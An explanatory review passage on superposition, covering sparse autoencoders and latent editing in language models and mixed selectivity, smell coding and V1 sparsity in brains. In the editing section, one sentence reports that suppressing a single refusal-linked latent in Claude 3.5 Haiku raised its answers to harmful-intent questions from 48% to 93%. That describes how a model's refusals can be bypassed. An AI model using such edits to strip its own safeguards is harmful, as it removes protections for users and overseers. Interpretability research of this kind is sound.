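Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version they froze $D$ at its random starting values, in another they froze $U$, and in a third they let the directions in $D$ move only if each kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

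An older experiment shows that people, too, easily find meaning in random directions. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most activated each neuron or random direction they tested in BERT, an early language model from Google. The annotators found a pattern about equally often for neurons and random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but finding them did not depend on choosing a direction with a special role in the network.

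| Random part | Test | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model (Karvonen and colleagues) | Identifying board properties from single latents | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess model (Karvonen and colleagues) | Rebuilding the board from reliable latents | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary (Korznikov and colleagues) | Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dictionary (Korznikov and colleagues) | Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
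| Dictionary (Korznikov and colleagues) | Changing a fact by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Direction in BERT (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Share of cases where annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% |

The dictionary results don't prove that autoencoders learn nothing, because the dictionaries were only partly random. With $D$ frozen, the autoencoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent by changing $U$. Under the limit of 0.8, a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can still reach an overlap of 0.6 with it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model behind some of these figures, typically overlap by about 0.02. The results do show that getting the directions right barely improves scores on these tests.

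Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true directions either. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. A TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them in the same setting. In a real language model, the true directions aren't known, so nobody could check how many an autoencoder had found.

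### Editing latents

If a latent represents something the model uses, changing it should change the output in a predictable way. Templeton and colleagues changed selected latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the outputs changed as expected from the latents' labels. They chose the examples and tuned the size of each change by hand, so their results show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

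Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activity, using data in which gender alone was enough to get every answer right. They identified 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier, and a person reviewed them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On data balanced by gender, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random latents left it at 24%. Shi and colleagues note that the person selecting the latents knew which bias to look for. Even so, the latents' labels were accurate enough to be used to correct the classifier.

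A single latent can have a large effect on a model's behavior. A November 2025 update on circuits research describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 48% when the questions came with a harmful intention, and suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The update did not broadly test what else suppressing the latent affected.

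In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues obtained directions without an autoencoder. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in a layer's activity would most increase the chance of producing that token, immediately or later. This gave more directions than the layer has dimensions. They approximated the activity that represented a concept with 16 of these directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced everything else instead.

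Sparse sums of overlapping directions can therefore control what a model produces. However, some effect was to be expected, because the team had defined the directions by their effect on the output. The number of directions came from the vocabulary, so the fact that it exceeds the number of dimensions doesn't show how many features the layer represents.

In general, a successful edit is evidence for a direction but not for overlap, because edits would work just as well in a layer whose features were all at right angles. It may not even be evidence for a learned direction, since the partly random dictionaries matched trained ones at changing facts. But in a test by Makelov and colleagues, trained dictionaries did much better than one with a frozen random $D$. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with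 "Mary", and checked whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as changing the names.

### Loss and width

Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a consequence of overlap that can be measured without identifying any features. The squared overlap between random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so doubling a model's width $m$ halves it. If interference from this overlap is the main source of error, the loss should also fall as $1/m$. The loss of their toy models did so when the models represented most features with overlapping directions.

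Shi and colleagues report that, in a fit to open language models, loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would reduce the part of the loss that depends on width by 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. The exponent differs from the predicted −1 by about twice the uncertainty, so the agreement is good but not exact.

An exponent near 1 fits overlapping directions better than one particular alternative, in which a model has no superposition, gives its $m$ dimensions to the $m$ most common tokens and ignores the rest. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to one over their rank. With 50,000 tokens, the ignored ones would therefore make up about 34% of the text at a width of 1,000 and 28% at a width of 2,000. If the loss were proportional to this share, doubling the width would reduce it by less than a fifth. In real models, an exponent near 1 means that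 doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

The theory predicts an exponent of 1 only for some sets of features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ is large enough, the exponent in the toy models approaches $2(\alpha - 1)$ instead. Liu and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ near 1 for tokens, in the range where they expect the $1/m$ rule to hold.

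However, the team treated tokens as the features and examined overlap only in the output layer, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token. This layer has far more tokens than dimensions, so its directions have to overlap. The measurements don't cover features such as "is in French" in the middle layers. Wider models also usually have more layers, so it is hard to attribute the fall in loss to width alone. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a model of fixed size and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

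### Circles and curves

All of these methods assume that a feature has a single direction, but Engels and colleagues found representations that may not fit this assumption. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane within the layer's activity, and so do the months.

Whether this counts as superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each day is a feature, the plane holds seven features in two dimensions, and the directions of neighbouring days overlap by about 0.62 when all seven are evenly spaced. A readout can still distinguish the days as long as only one is active. If the feature is "day of the week", with a position on a circle as its value, the plane holds one two-dimensional feature and there is no overlap. The same activity therefore gives 3.5 features per dimension under the first definition and 0.5 under the second.

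How the model uses the circle might help decide between these interpretations. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then replaced only the activity in the circle's plane with activity from another question. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activity. The plane therefore contains much of the information the model needs to answer, but this does not prove that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. In the word models of Prieto and colleagues, twelve separate month features also formed a circle, simply because of how the words occur together in text.

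Curved representations also inflate the number of latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders describing curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B covered each curve with many latents, each active along one stretch, instead of finding a few directions that span it. For example, years had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. An autoencoder can therefore produce a long list of sensible, easily labelled latents from a few dimensions that don't contain that many separate features.

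### Has anyone counted the features?

The obvious way to count a model's features is to list properties and train a probe for each. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than a hundred properties, fewer than the 512 dimensions in even a narrow layer of the smallest Pythia model they studied. A longer list would not be enough to show superposition. If probes can detect "is in French" and "mentions a dog", they can also detect any weighted sum of the two, and these sums should not all count as features. The choice of properties therefore needs some independent justification.

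Linear probes would also miss most of the superposition. For $d$ uncorrelated features in $m$ dimensions, the average $R^2$ of linear readouts cannot exceed $m/d$, so at most 568 such features could reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 in 512 dimensions. A layer might represent thousands of rare features that a threshold could recover, but counting features by this $R^2$ cutoff would give barely more features than dimensions.

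Superposition is easy to show only for tokens. A language model's input layer gives tens of thousands of tokens distinct vectors in a few thousand dimensions, and a lookup table can recover the token from its vector. This meets the definition of superposition, but each vector represents only one token, just as four on-off neurons can represent any one of sixteen coloured shapes at a time. Distinct vectors do not require training, and they do not show that a layer can represent thousands of features in changing combinations.

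For the layers in between, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer an estimate based on sparse autoencoders. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity across many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

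In Pythia-70M, an early layer had the largest number of effective features. Its autoencoder used 21,000 latents, which corresponds to 5,600 effective features (about 11 per neuron) according to the paper's text, but 10,000 (about 20 per neuron) according to a figure caption. Small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences showed no superposition by this measure, since they never had more effective features than neurons.

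Either number for Pythia would mean a great deal of superposition if effective features were recoverable features, but the calculation does not test whether they are. An autoencoder that spread its activity equally over 30,000 latents would yield 30,000 effective features whatever the layer represented. Bereska and colleagues found that the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

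A newer method gives a total that depends less on the researcher's choice. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model (about 67 million parameters) into simple components. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active latents in comparable dictionaries grew with dictionary size. But these components are pieces of the model's computation spread over four layers, so their number cannot be compared with the dimensions of any one layer.

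## Do brain neurons that respond to many things show superposition?

Researchers who study animals usually have a list of features because they design the task, but the list is short. A typical experiment varies two to four things and records hundreds of neurons, many of which respond to several of those things (mixed selectivity). The rotated code in the first section shows that linear mixing is not evidence of superposition. Nonlinear mixing looks more promising as evidence, and neuroscientists have studied it most.

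### Pure, linear and nonlinear responses

Suppose an animal sees object A or B while following rule 1 or rule 2. The table gives the firing rates, in spikes per second, of three imaginary neurons and a weighted sum of those rates.

| Object and rule | Neuron P | Neuron L | Neuron N | 2L − P − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, rule 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B, rule 1 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
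| B, rule 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

Neuron P has pure selectivity because only the object affects it. Neuron L has linear mixed selectivity because object B adds 10 spikes and rule 2 adds 5, each regardless of the other. Neuron N has nonlinear mixed selectivity because changing the rule has no effect when the object is A but adds 20 spikes when the object is B.

Suppose the animal should press a lever for A under rule 2 and for B under rule 1, but not in the other two cases. This is an exclusive-or problem, because the animal should press only when exactly one of "the object is B" and "the rule is 2" is true. No weighted sum of P and L can solve it. For each of these neurons, the rates in the first and last rows add up to the same total as the rates in the middle two (20 for P, 25 for L), so the two totals are also equal for any weighted sum of P and L. But a correct readout has to be above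 its threshold in both middle rows and below it in the other two, so its total for the middle rows must be larger. The two totals differ for neuron N, and the values in the last column solve the problem.

P and L place the four conditions at the corners of a parallelogram, and N moves one corner out of the plane. The conditions then span three dimensions, the maximum for four points.

A common test for nonlinear mixing checks whether two variables have separate effects on a neuron's firing rate that add together. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, for example, first fits a separate effect for each variable and then adds a term for their combination. The neuron counts as nonlinear if the extra term is needed. But the result depends on the scale used for the firing rate. A neuron that fires at 5, 10, 10 and 20 spikes in the four conditions is nonlinear by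 this test, but on a logarithmic scale its two effects add, because each doubles the rate.

### Monkeys remembering two objects

The best-known evidence comes from *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013). The team reanalysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in holding information and applying rules. The recordings came from two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. In one version of the task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and had to report whether it matched the first. In the other, it had to look at the two remembered objects in their original order. Each sequence used two different objects from a set of four, so there were 12 possible sequences and, across both versions of the task, 24 conditions.

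Many of the neurons responded to mixtures of the task version and the two objects. Even after the team removed every neuron's average preference for one of these variables, a decoder could still recover that variable from the population's activity, because the responses to particular combinations remained.

The team estimated the dimension of the activity by counting how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, such divisions, and a linear readout can learn more of them when the activity has more dimensions. Pure and linear mixed neurons can span at most eight dimensions here, no matter how many neurons there are: one for overall activity, one for the task version and three for each of the two objects. The estimate from the data approached the maximum of 24.

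That estimate relies on neurons that nobody recorded. The team created them by relabelling the objects, to find out what a larger population could do. If a recorded neuron preferred object A, for instance, a copy of it could prefer object B. This assumes that the prefrontal cortex treats the four objects interchangeably, which is plausible for arbitrary pictures. But relabelling also creates diversity. It turns a single neuron that responds only to "A, then B" in one version of the task into 12 neurons, one for every sequence, and these span 12 dimensions. The team therefore observed the nonlinear responses but extrapolated the nearly maximal dimension from them.

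The dimension fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify the objects. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the responses. Mice that had to combine two cues by exclusive-or to decide which way to turn showed a similar result. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the correct combination on error trials. Distraction might separately cause both the loss of information and the mistakes, but the mice completed error trials about as quickly as correct ones, which makes simple inattention less likely.

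### Separating conditions and generalising across them

A code that separates every condition from every other can make it hard to generalize to new situations. Suppose we train a readout to tell object A from object B under rule 1 only. The readout can use P and L from the table, but neuron N fires equally for both objects under rule 1, so the training provides no information about how to use N under rule 2.

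Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied this problem in model neurons with random connections. Neurons that respond to fewer input combinations separate similar inputs better but respond less consistently to noisy versions of the same input. The best compromise depended on the task, but in the realistic cases they analysed, it was for each neuron to respond to about a tenth of the inputs.

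*The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measured both properties in monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A hidden context determined the correct action for each image and whether that action earned a reward. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Once the monkeys had seen one or more images in the new context, they performed above chance on the rest, so they were inferring the switch rather than relearning each image.

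Four images in two contexts make eight types of trial, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action. The team measured separation as the average accuracy of a linear readout over all 35 divisions, where 0.5 is chance. To measure generalisation, they trained a readout on some trial types and tested it on others. For example, they might train a readout for context only on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones.

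Without noise, a purely linear code generalises perfectly because its four points form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are parallel, but a linear readout cannot compute exclusive-or from it. A fully random code allows exclusive-or but does not generalise. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a moderately distorted parallelogram allows both, because lifting one corner slightly out of the plane lets a linear readout divide the four points into any two groups while the sides stay nearly parallel.

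Their recordings of 1,378 neurons fitted this compromise. Just before a new image appeared, accuracy over the 35 divisions averaged 0.70 in the hippocampus and about 0.75 in two prefrontal areas, higher than in a simulated linear code that generalised equally well. Almost every division was decodable, but very few generalised, and the best of these included the context and reward of the previous trial. Decoding accuracy alone would not have shown which divisions generalised. For example, shortly after the image appeared, a readout in one prefrontal area identified the context with about 90% accuracy but generalised to new trial types only at chance level.

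Generalisation for context also fell on error trials, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. The paper contrasts this with ordinary decoding of context, which did not fall significantly. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary decoding fell nearly as much in the two prefrontal areas, by 0.06 and 0.05, but with about three times the uncertainty.

Some evidence from humans supports this. Researchers recorded neurons in several brain areas while neurosurgical patients solved an inference task. Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a form that generalised, and only once the patients had learned to make the inference. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's account of the work, concludes that the hippocampus is important for acquiring abstract knowledge quickly.

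### How learning changes the mixture

Rigotti's monkeys were already experts when the recordings began, whereas Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from the first session onward in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. Two macaques saw a blue or green colour followed by a square or diamond, and an exclusive-or of colour and shape determined whether they got a reward. They only had to keep their eyes still, but over several weeks they increasingly looked away early on trials that would not be rewarded.

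At first, the neurons' preferences for colour, shape and the exclusive-or looked randomly distributed, and a readout could decode all three. With learning, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the exclusive-or stayed about as easy. The average decoding accuracy over all divisions fell, and the neurons moved towards responding mainly to whether the combination would earn a reward. The paper shows mathematically that such a code solves the task with the least total firing.

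In a second experiment, new colours followed the same rules as the old ones. Early in learning, a neuron's preference between the two old colours did not reliably predict its preference between the corresponding new ones (the correlation was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. The team moved the electrodes between sessions, so these results come from successive samples of neurons and do not show how individual neurons changed.

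At the end point of the first experiment, a neuron fires 5, 15, 15 and 5 spikes in the four conditions, which is as nonlinear as a neuron can be. But if every neuron responds this way, the population has only one dimension. Nonlinear mixing therefore adds dimensions only when neurons mix the variables in different ways.

It is not clear why Rigotti's expert monkeys had such a high-dimensional code while Wójcik's moved away from one. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. Their animals were trained on a single, complete task from the start, and one feature (the width of the shape) never mattered. Many other experiments teach a task in parts or keep changing which information is relevant, so their animals may benefit from keeping all of the information available.

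### Mixing features and mixing objects

Mixing can also protect a code against noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020). For the coloured shapes in the first section, the code with four colour neurons and four shape neurons represents a green square with two active neurons, each with an activity of 1. Changing only the colour turns one neuron off and another on, so the nearest alternatives are at a distance of √2. The code with one neuron per coloured shape has only one active neuron, which can have an activity of √2 for the same total squared activity. Every alternative is then at a distance of 2. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance that the noisy activity is closer to a particular nearest alternative than to the true object is 0.23% in the first code and 0.003%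 in the second.

This reliability requires more neurons, 16 instead of eight in the example. Johnston and colleagues note that randomly connected networks would need many more neurons than the minimum to mix nearly all the variables at once, although learning in the cortex could make this more efficient.

In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015), Orhan and Ma take a much less favourable view of mixing because they study several objects seen at once. Experiments suggest that a cortical neuron's response to two objects combines its responses to each one alone, and is often close to their average. Some of these combinations make it very hard to recover the individual objects.

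A simplified version with two neurons shows the size of the problem. The first neuron gives a weight of $w$ to the value of object 1 and $1-w$ to object 2, and the second does the opposite. If both have independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best unbiased estimate of either object has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{(2w-1)^2}$$

Without mixing ($w = 1$), the variance is $\sigma^2$. It rises to $2.5\sigma^2$ at a weight of 75% and $13\sigma^2$ at 60%. At 50%, both neurons respond to the same average of the two objects, so their responses can't be used to estimate either one. Halving all the responses without mixing them would only raise the variance to $4\sigma^2$. In their more realistic models, Orhan and Ma likewise found that mixing usually reduces accuracy more than even a large reduction in response strength. The loss is smaller if neurons mix the objects in different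 proportions.

Keemink and van Rossum (2017) found that when a population of neurons encodes several stimuli at once, estimates of those stimuli can also become biased and correlated with one another. The bias shrinks slowly as noise falls and disappears only when there is no noise.

These results are compatible with the benefits that Rigotti and Johnston describe. In Johnston's model, neurons combine the features of one object, a readout has to identify the combination, and neurons can be added for new combinations. In Orhan and Ma's model, the population is fixed, a common rule pulls its responses towards an average, and a readout has to estimate the value of each object separately. Both models benefit when neurons mix in different ways, because neurons that all mix in the same way add few dimensions and leave the objects hard to separate.

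Orhan and Ma's problem is also closer to interference between features. At a weight of 60%, the directions of the two objects are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which overlap by 0.92 once scaled to length one. But with only two values and two neurons, the right weights can remove all the interference, as they did for the French recipe. The only drawback is that these weights amplify noise. Large overlap can therefore occur in a brain that doesn't represent more features than it has neurons.

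### Are there types of neuron?

Researchers also disagree about whether mixed neurons fall into groups. In *Frontal Cortex Neuron Types Categorically Encode Single Decision Variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats during a task that combined perceptual judgements with differences in reward. A clustering method not based on any theory of choice sorted the neurons into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one quantity in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure below the cortex, mostly carried a single quantity, the overall value of the choice.

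Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for such groups in a public dataset of more than 14,000 units (presumed single neurons) from 43 cortical regions of mice performing a decision task. If neurons fall into types, they should form separate clusters when each is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to different variables. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that the points formed "an undefined blob" everywhere except in the primary sensory areas. Clusters did appear when the team compared areas with one another. A linear readout could also solve more than 90% of the possible classifications in every area. The study has since appeared in Nature, and the team is now checking whether human neurons show the same pattern, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute.

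The two studies used different species, tasks and brain areas, so both could be right. A task with more quantities to track could reveal groups of neurons that look the same in a simpler task. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found signs of both arrangements in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Some neurons responded only to a number, its order or the decision, while others responded to a mix of these.

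Mixed neurons can also form categories. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish mixed neurons that form such groups from those that don't. The presence of groups doesn't determine whether features overlap. A rotated code can have no groups and no overlap, and a population with clear groups can contain superposition if each group represents two features in opposite directions.

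### Expanding a few variables or packing many features

In the first table, two variables occupy three dimensions because the third neuron responds to their combination. This is expansion, which uses extra neurons to spread a few variables over more dimensions. Superposition usually means packing, which fits many features into a smaller number of dimensions. A neuron can respond to several things in either case, so we can't tell which is happening from its responses alone.

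The experiment by Bernardi and colleagues shows how easily one can mistake expansion for packing. The average activities for eight types of trial differ along at most seven dimensions, but a linear readout could recover nearly all of the 35 divisions of those types into two groups of four. A code with one neuron for each type would support all 35 divisions without any overlap between the eight patterns, because a readout could add up the four neurons on one side of a division. The divisions are also far from separate features, since at most seven of them can be uncorrelated with one another across the eight types. Dividing the number of divisions by the number of dimensions, in the spirit of the count of recoverable features per dimension that Shi and colleagues use, would therefore give a misleading figure of about five.

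The same reasoning applies to any number of conditions. Across $c$ equally common conditions, at most $c-1$ features can be uncorrelated, and the average activities can differ along at most $c-1$ dimensions. A population that reaches this maximum has as many dimensions as uncorrelated features, so it doesn't need to pack them. The nearly maximal dimension that Rigotti found is therefore, if anything, evidence against packing within that task. It doesn't show whether the same neurons pack the thousands of other things they might represent outside the task.

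Evidence for superposition would require recordings from many more conditions, with several features present at once in changing combinations. The activity would need to have fewer dimensions than there are uncorrelated features, and a single readout would need to recover all of these features, even in combinations not used to fit it. The error in reading out each feature should also depend on how much it overlaps with the other features present, as the interference formula predicts. Ordinary noise would not produce this pattern of errors, but neurons that suppress one another when several stimuli appear could distort it.

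Features might overlap in a recording only because it includes too few neurons. Suppose a brain area has a million neurons and represents 1,000 features at right angles, each spread over most of the neurons. A recording of 200 neurons has only 200 dimensions, so the 1,000 directions must overlap within it, typically by about $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. A researcher could find more features than neurons in the recording, and recover them whenever few were active, even though the area itself has no superposition. Recording more neurons would help distinguish the two cases. With 800 neurons, overlap due to sampling should halve to about 0.035, while any overlap in the area itself would remain. Task experiments with only a few conditions cannot make this comparison for thousands of features, and researchers who look for overlapping features directly have turned to the visual cortex instead.

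## Do brains carry more features than they have neurons or channels?

Anatomists have counted the channels for smell. Each olfactory neuron in the nose typically uses one type of receptor, and neurons that share a type send their signals to the same small balls of nerve endings, called glomeruli. Timing aside, the neural response to a smell at this stage can therefore have no more dimensions than there are receptor types. A fruit fly has about 50 types, a person about 400 and a mouse about 1,000, but many thousands of molecules have a smell. Most receptors respond to several molecules and most molecules activate several receptors, so the code is distributed and the patterns for different molecules overlap.

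The number of smells an animal can tell apart is weak evidence of superposition. In 2014, Bushdid and colleagues estimated that people can distinguish more than a trillion mixtures, and critics soon showed that small changes to the analysis moved the estimate by many orders of magnitude. Even a trillion smells would need only 40 on-off channels, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Like the four-neuron code for coloured shapes, such a code works for only one item at a time. Superposition also requires that the animal can recover one odour while others are present.

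Rokni and colleagues showed in 2014 that mice can learn to report whether a target odour is present in unpredictable mixtures of up to 14 odours. The researchers separately imaged how the glomeruli responded to each odour alone. The task became harder the more the target's pattern overlapped with those of the background odours, as the interference formula predicts. This is good evidence that overlapping patterns interfere, but the experiment used far fewer odours than a mouse has receptor types, so it doesn't show more features than channels.

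### From 50 glomeruli to 2,000 Kenyon cells

The fly's next stage has many more neurons. About 150 projection neurons carry signals from the glomeruli to the mushroom body, where the fly learns which smells predict food or danger. About 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain receive these signals, and each cell has about seven inputs. In 2013, Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. Some glomeruli supplied more inputs than others, but knowing some of a cell's inputs didn't help predict the rest, so the wiring looked random. A typical odour activates 5% to 10% of the cells.

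A simplified version shows why this arrangement reduces overlap. Suppose every odour turns on 25 of the 50 glomeruli, and a Kenyon cell with seven randomly chosen glomeruli fires if at least six of them are on. An odour then activates 4.9% of the cells, or about 98 of 2,000. Two odours share far fewer Kenyon cells than glomeruli:

| Active glomeruli in common | Active Kenyon cells in common |
|---|---|
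| 13 of 25 (about chance) | 5% |
| 15 of 25 | 10% |
| 20 of 25 | 33% |

Part of this drop reflects chance overlap, since unrelated odours share half of their active glomeruli by chance but only 5% of their active Kenyon cells. Correlations, which correct for chance overlap, also fall, from 0.2 to 0.05 in the second row and from 0.6 to 0.3 in the third. A Kenyon cell is sensitive to small differences because it needs nearly all of its inputs to be active. If five of the 25 active glomeruli change, there is only a 22% chance that any given six of the 25 all stay active.

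A fixed threshold would not keep activity sparse, because an odour that turned on 30 glomeruli instead of 25 would activate 14% of the cells. In the fly, a single large inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain collects signals from all the Kenyon cells and suppresses them, so stronger input produces stronger inhibition. When Lin and colleagues blocked this feedback in 2014, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour, the patterns for different odours became more alike, and the flies could no longer learn to tell similar odours apart, although they could still distinguish dissimilar ones.

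Using the connectome, the map of every connection, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the wiring is not completely random. Glomeruli that respond mainly to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would produce. In simulations, this bias made odours harder to discriminate than random wiring did, except when all the signals came through those mostly food-related inputs. The bias may reduce the fly's general capacity somewhat while improving discrimination among the smells that matter most to it.

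The Kenyon cells are an expansion as defined in the previous section, because their thresholds spread signals from 50 channels over more dimensions. If there is packing, it happens earlier, in the glomeruli.

### Smell as compressed sensing

Several theorists treat the glomeruli as compressed sensing. Each kind of molecule is a feature, a natural odour contains only a few of them, and each receptor type measures a different weighted sum. With 10,000 possible molecules, the threshold given earlier for basis pursuit with random directions suggests that an ideal solver could identify about five at once from the fly's 50 channels and about 60 from a person's 400. These figures are rough because the formula assumes very wide layers, no noise and responses that add linearly.

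People do much worse than an ideal solver. Laing and Francis found in 1989 that people could rarely name more than three or four components of an odor mixture, even when they knew each component well. This gives no sign that the brain solves the full problem, but it doesn't rule out the model, since someone may fail to name a component that their glomeruli still represent.

The models also add up the responses to separate molecules, which often overestimates the response to a mixture, because molecules compete for receptors and some block receptors that others activate. Qin and colleagues (2019) therefore gave their model receptors a limited response range and looked for the sensitivities that preserve the most information about a mixture. The best receptors ignored a substantial share of molecules, because broader tuning detects more molecules but also causes more interference. If the receptors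 were active at rest, it also helped if some molecules reduced that activity. Both results agree with existing recordings, but that is a fairly weak test, since receptors could have these properties for other reasons.

Zhang and Sharpee (2016) made a more specific prediction with a model that recovers the molecules in a single pass if the connections from the glomeruli to the next stage match the patterns that odours produce. Random wiring would not produce this match, and the food bias in the fly connectome produces at most a partial one. So there is little evidence that the circuit reconstructs a list of molecules, although it clearly separates similar odours.

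### The optic nerve and the visual cortex

The eye also sends its signals through fewer channels than it has receptors. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) give figures of 100 million photoreceptors and 1 million optic nerve fibres, followed by more than 100 million neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1).

The ratio of 100 photoreceptors to one fibre does not by itself show packing, because photoreceptors are not features and their signals are highly redundant. Nearby points in an image usually have similar brightness. If two neighbouring receptors have a correlation of 0.9, a fibre that transmits only their sum keeps 95% of the pair's variance. The eye also discards fine detail away from the centre of gaze, which makes a word off to one side hard to read. Neither combining correlated signals nor discarding detail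 requires overlapping feature directions. The toy model without a ReLU compresses its input in much the same way.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 model applies sparse coding to small patches of photographs. It rebuilds each patch as a sum of learned patterns of light and dark, with one model neuron for each pattern. The model learned small oriented edges, much like those that simple cells in V1 respond to most strongly. Olshausen and Field later found that the match was best when the model had more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. Beyeler and colleagues connect this to the increase in neurons from the optic nerve to V1.

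When there are more patterns than dimensions, the patterns must overlap. Here they overlap in the image and the optic nerve, and the model of V1 separates them by giving each pattern its own neuron. Because V1 computes its responses from the optic nerve's fibres, the claim that a million fibres carry 100 million features requires an independent reason to count each V1 neuron's preferred pattern as a feature. The same applies to counting features with a long list of probes for a language model.

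The original model also allows negative activity, which real neurons don't have. Patrik Hoyer later required activity to be non-negative, and Beyeler and colleagues say the resulting patterns resembled those of V1 neurons more closely. They also warn that the theory of sparse coding is separate from the observation that few neurons are active, and cite evidence that V1 activity is less sparse than many had assumed.

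### How sparse is V1?

The most extreme measurement comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They used a fluorescent calcium indicator to image about 1,000 neurons at once in each of two awake macaques while the monkeys viewed 2,250 natural images three times each. On average, only 0.49% of the neurons in one monkey (six of 1,225) and 0.42% in the other (four of 982) responded to an image at more than half of their own maximum.

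These percentages depend on the definition of a strong response. A neuron's maximum over 2,250 images is an extreme value, so few responses will reach half of it even in a less sparse code. If firing rates followed an exponential distribution, a neuron would exceed half of its maximum on just under 2% of the images. The measured 0.5% is about a quarter of that, which is still a large difference, but much smaller than 0.5% suggests on its own.

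Tang and colleagues also tested how much the strong responses matter. A decoder choosing among 2,250 images picked the right one 54% of the time in the first monkey, compared with 0.04% by chance. Accuracy fell to 28% when they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero. It also fell by about half when they removed only that strongest 0.5%. But near-maximal accuracy required the strongest 40% of responses, so weaker responses also carry information about the image.

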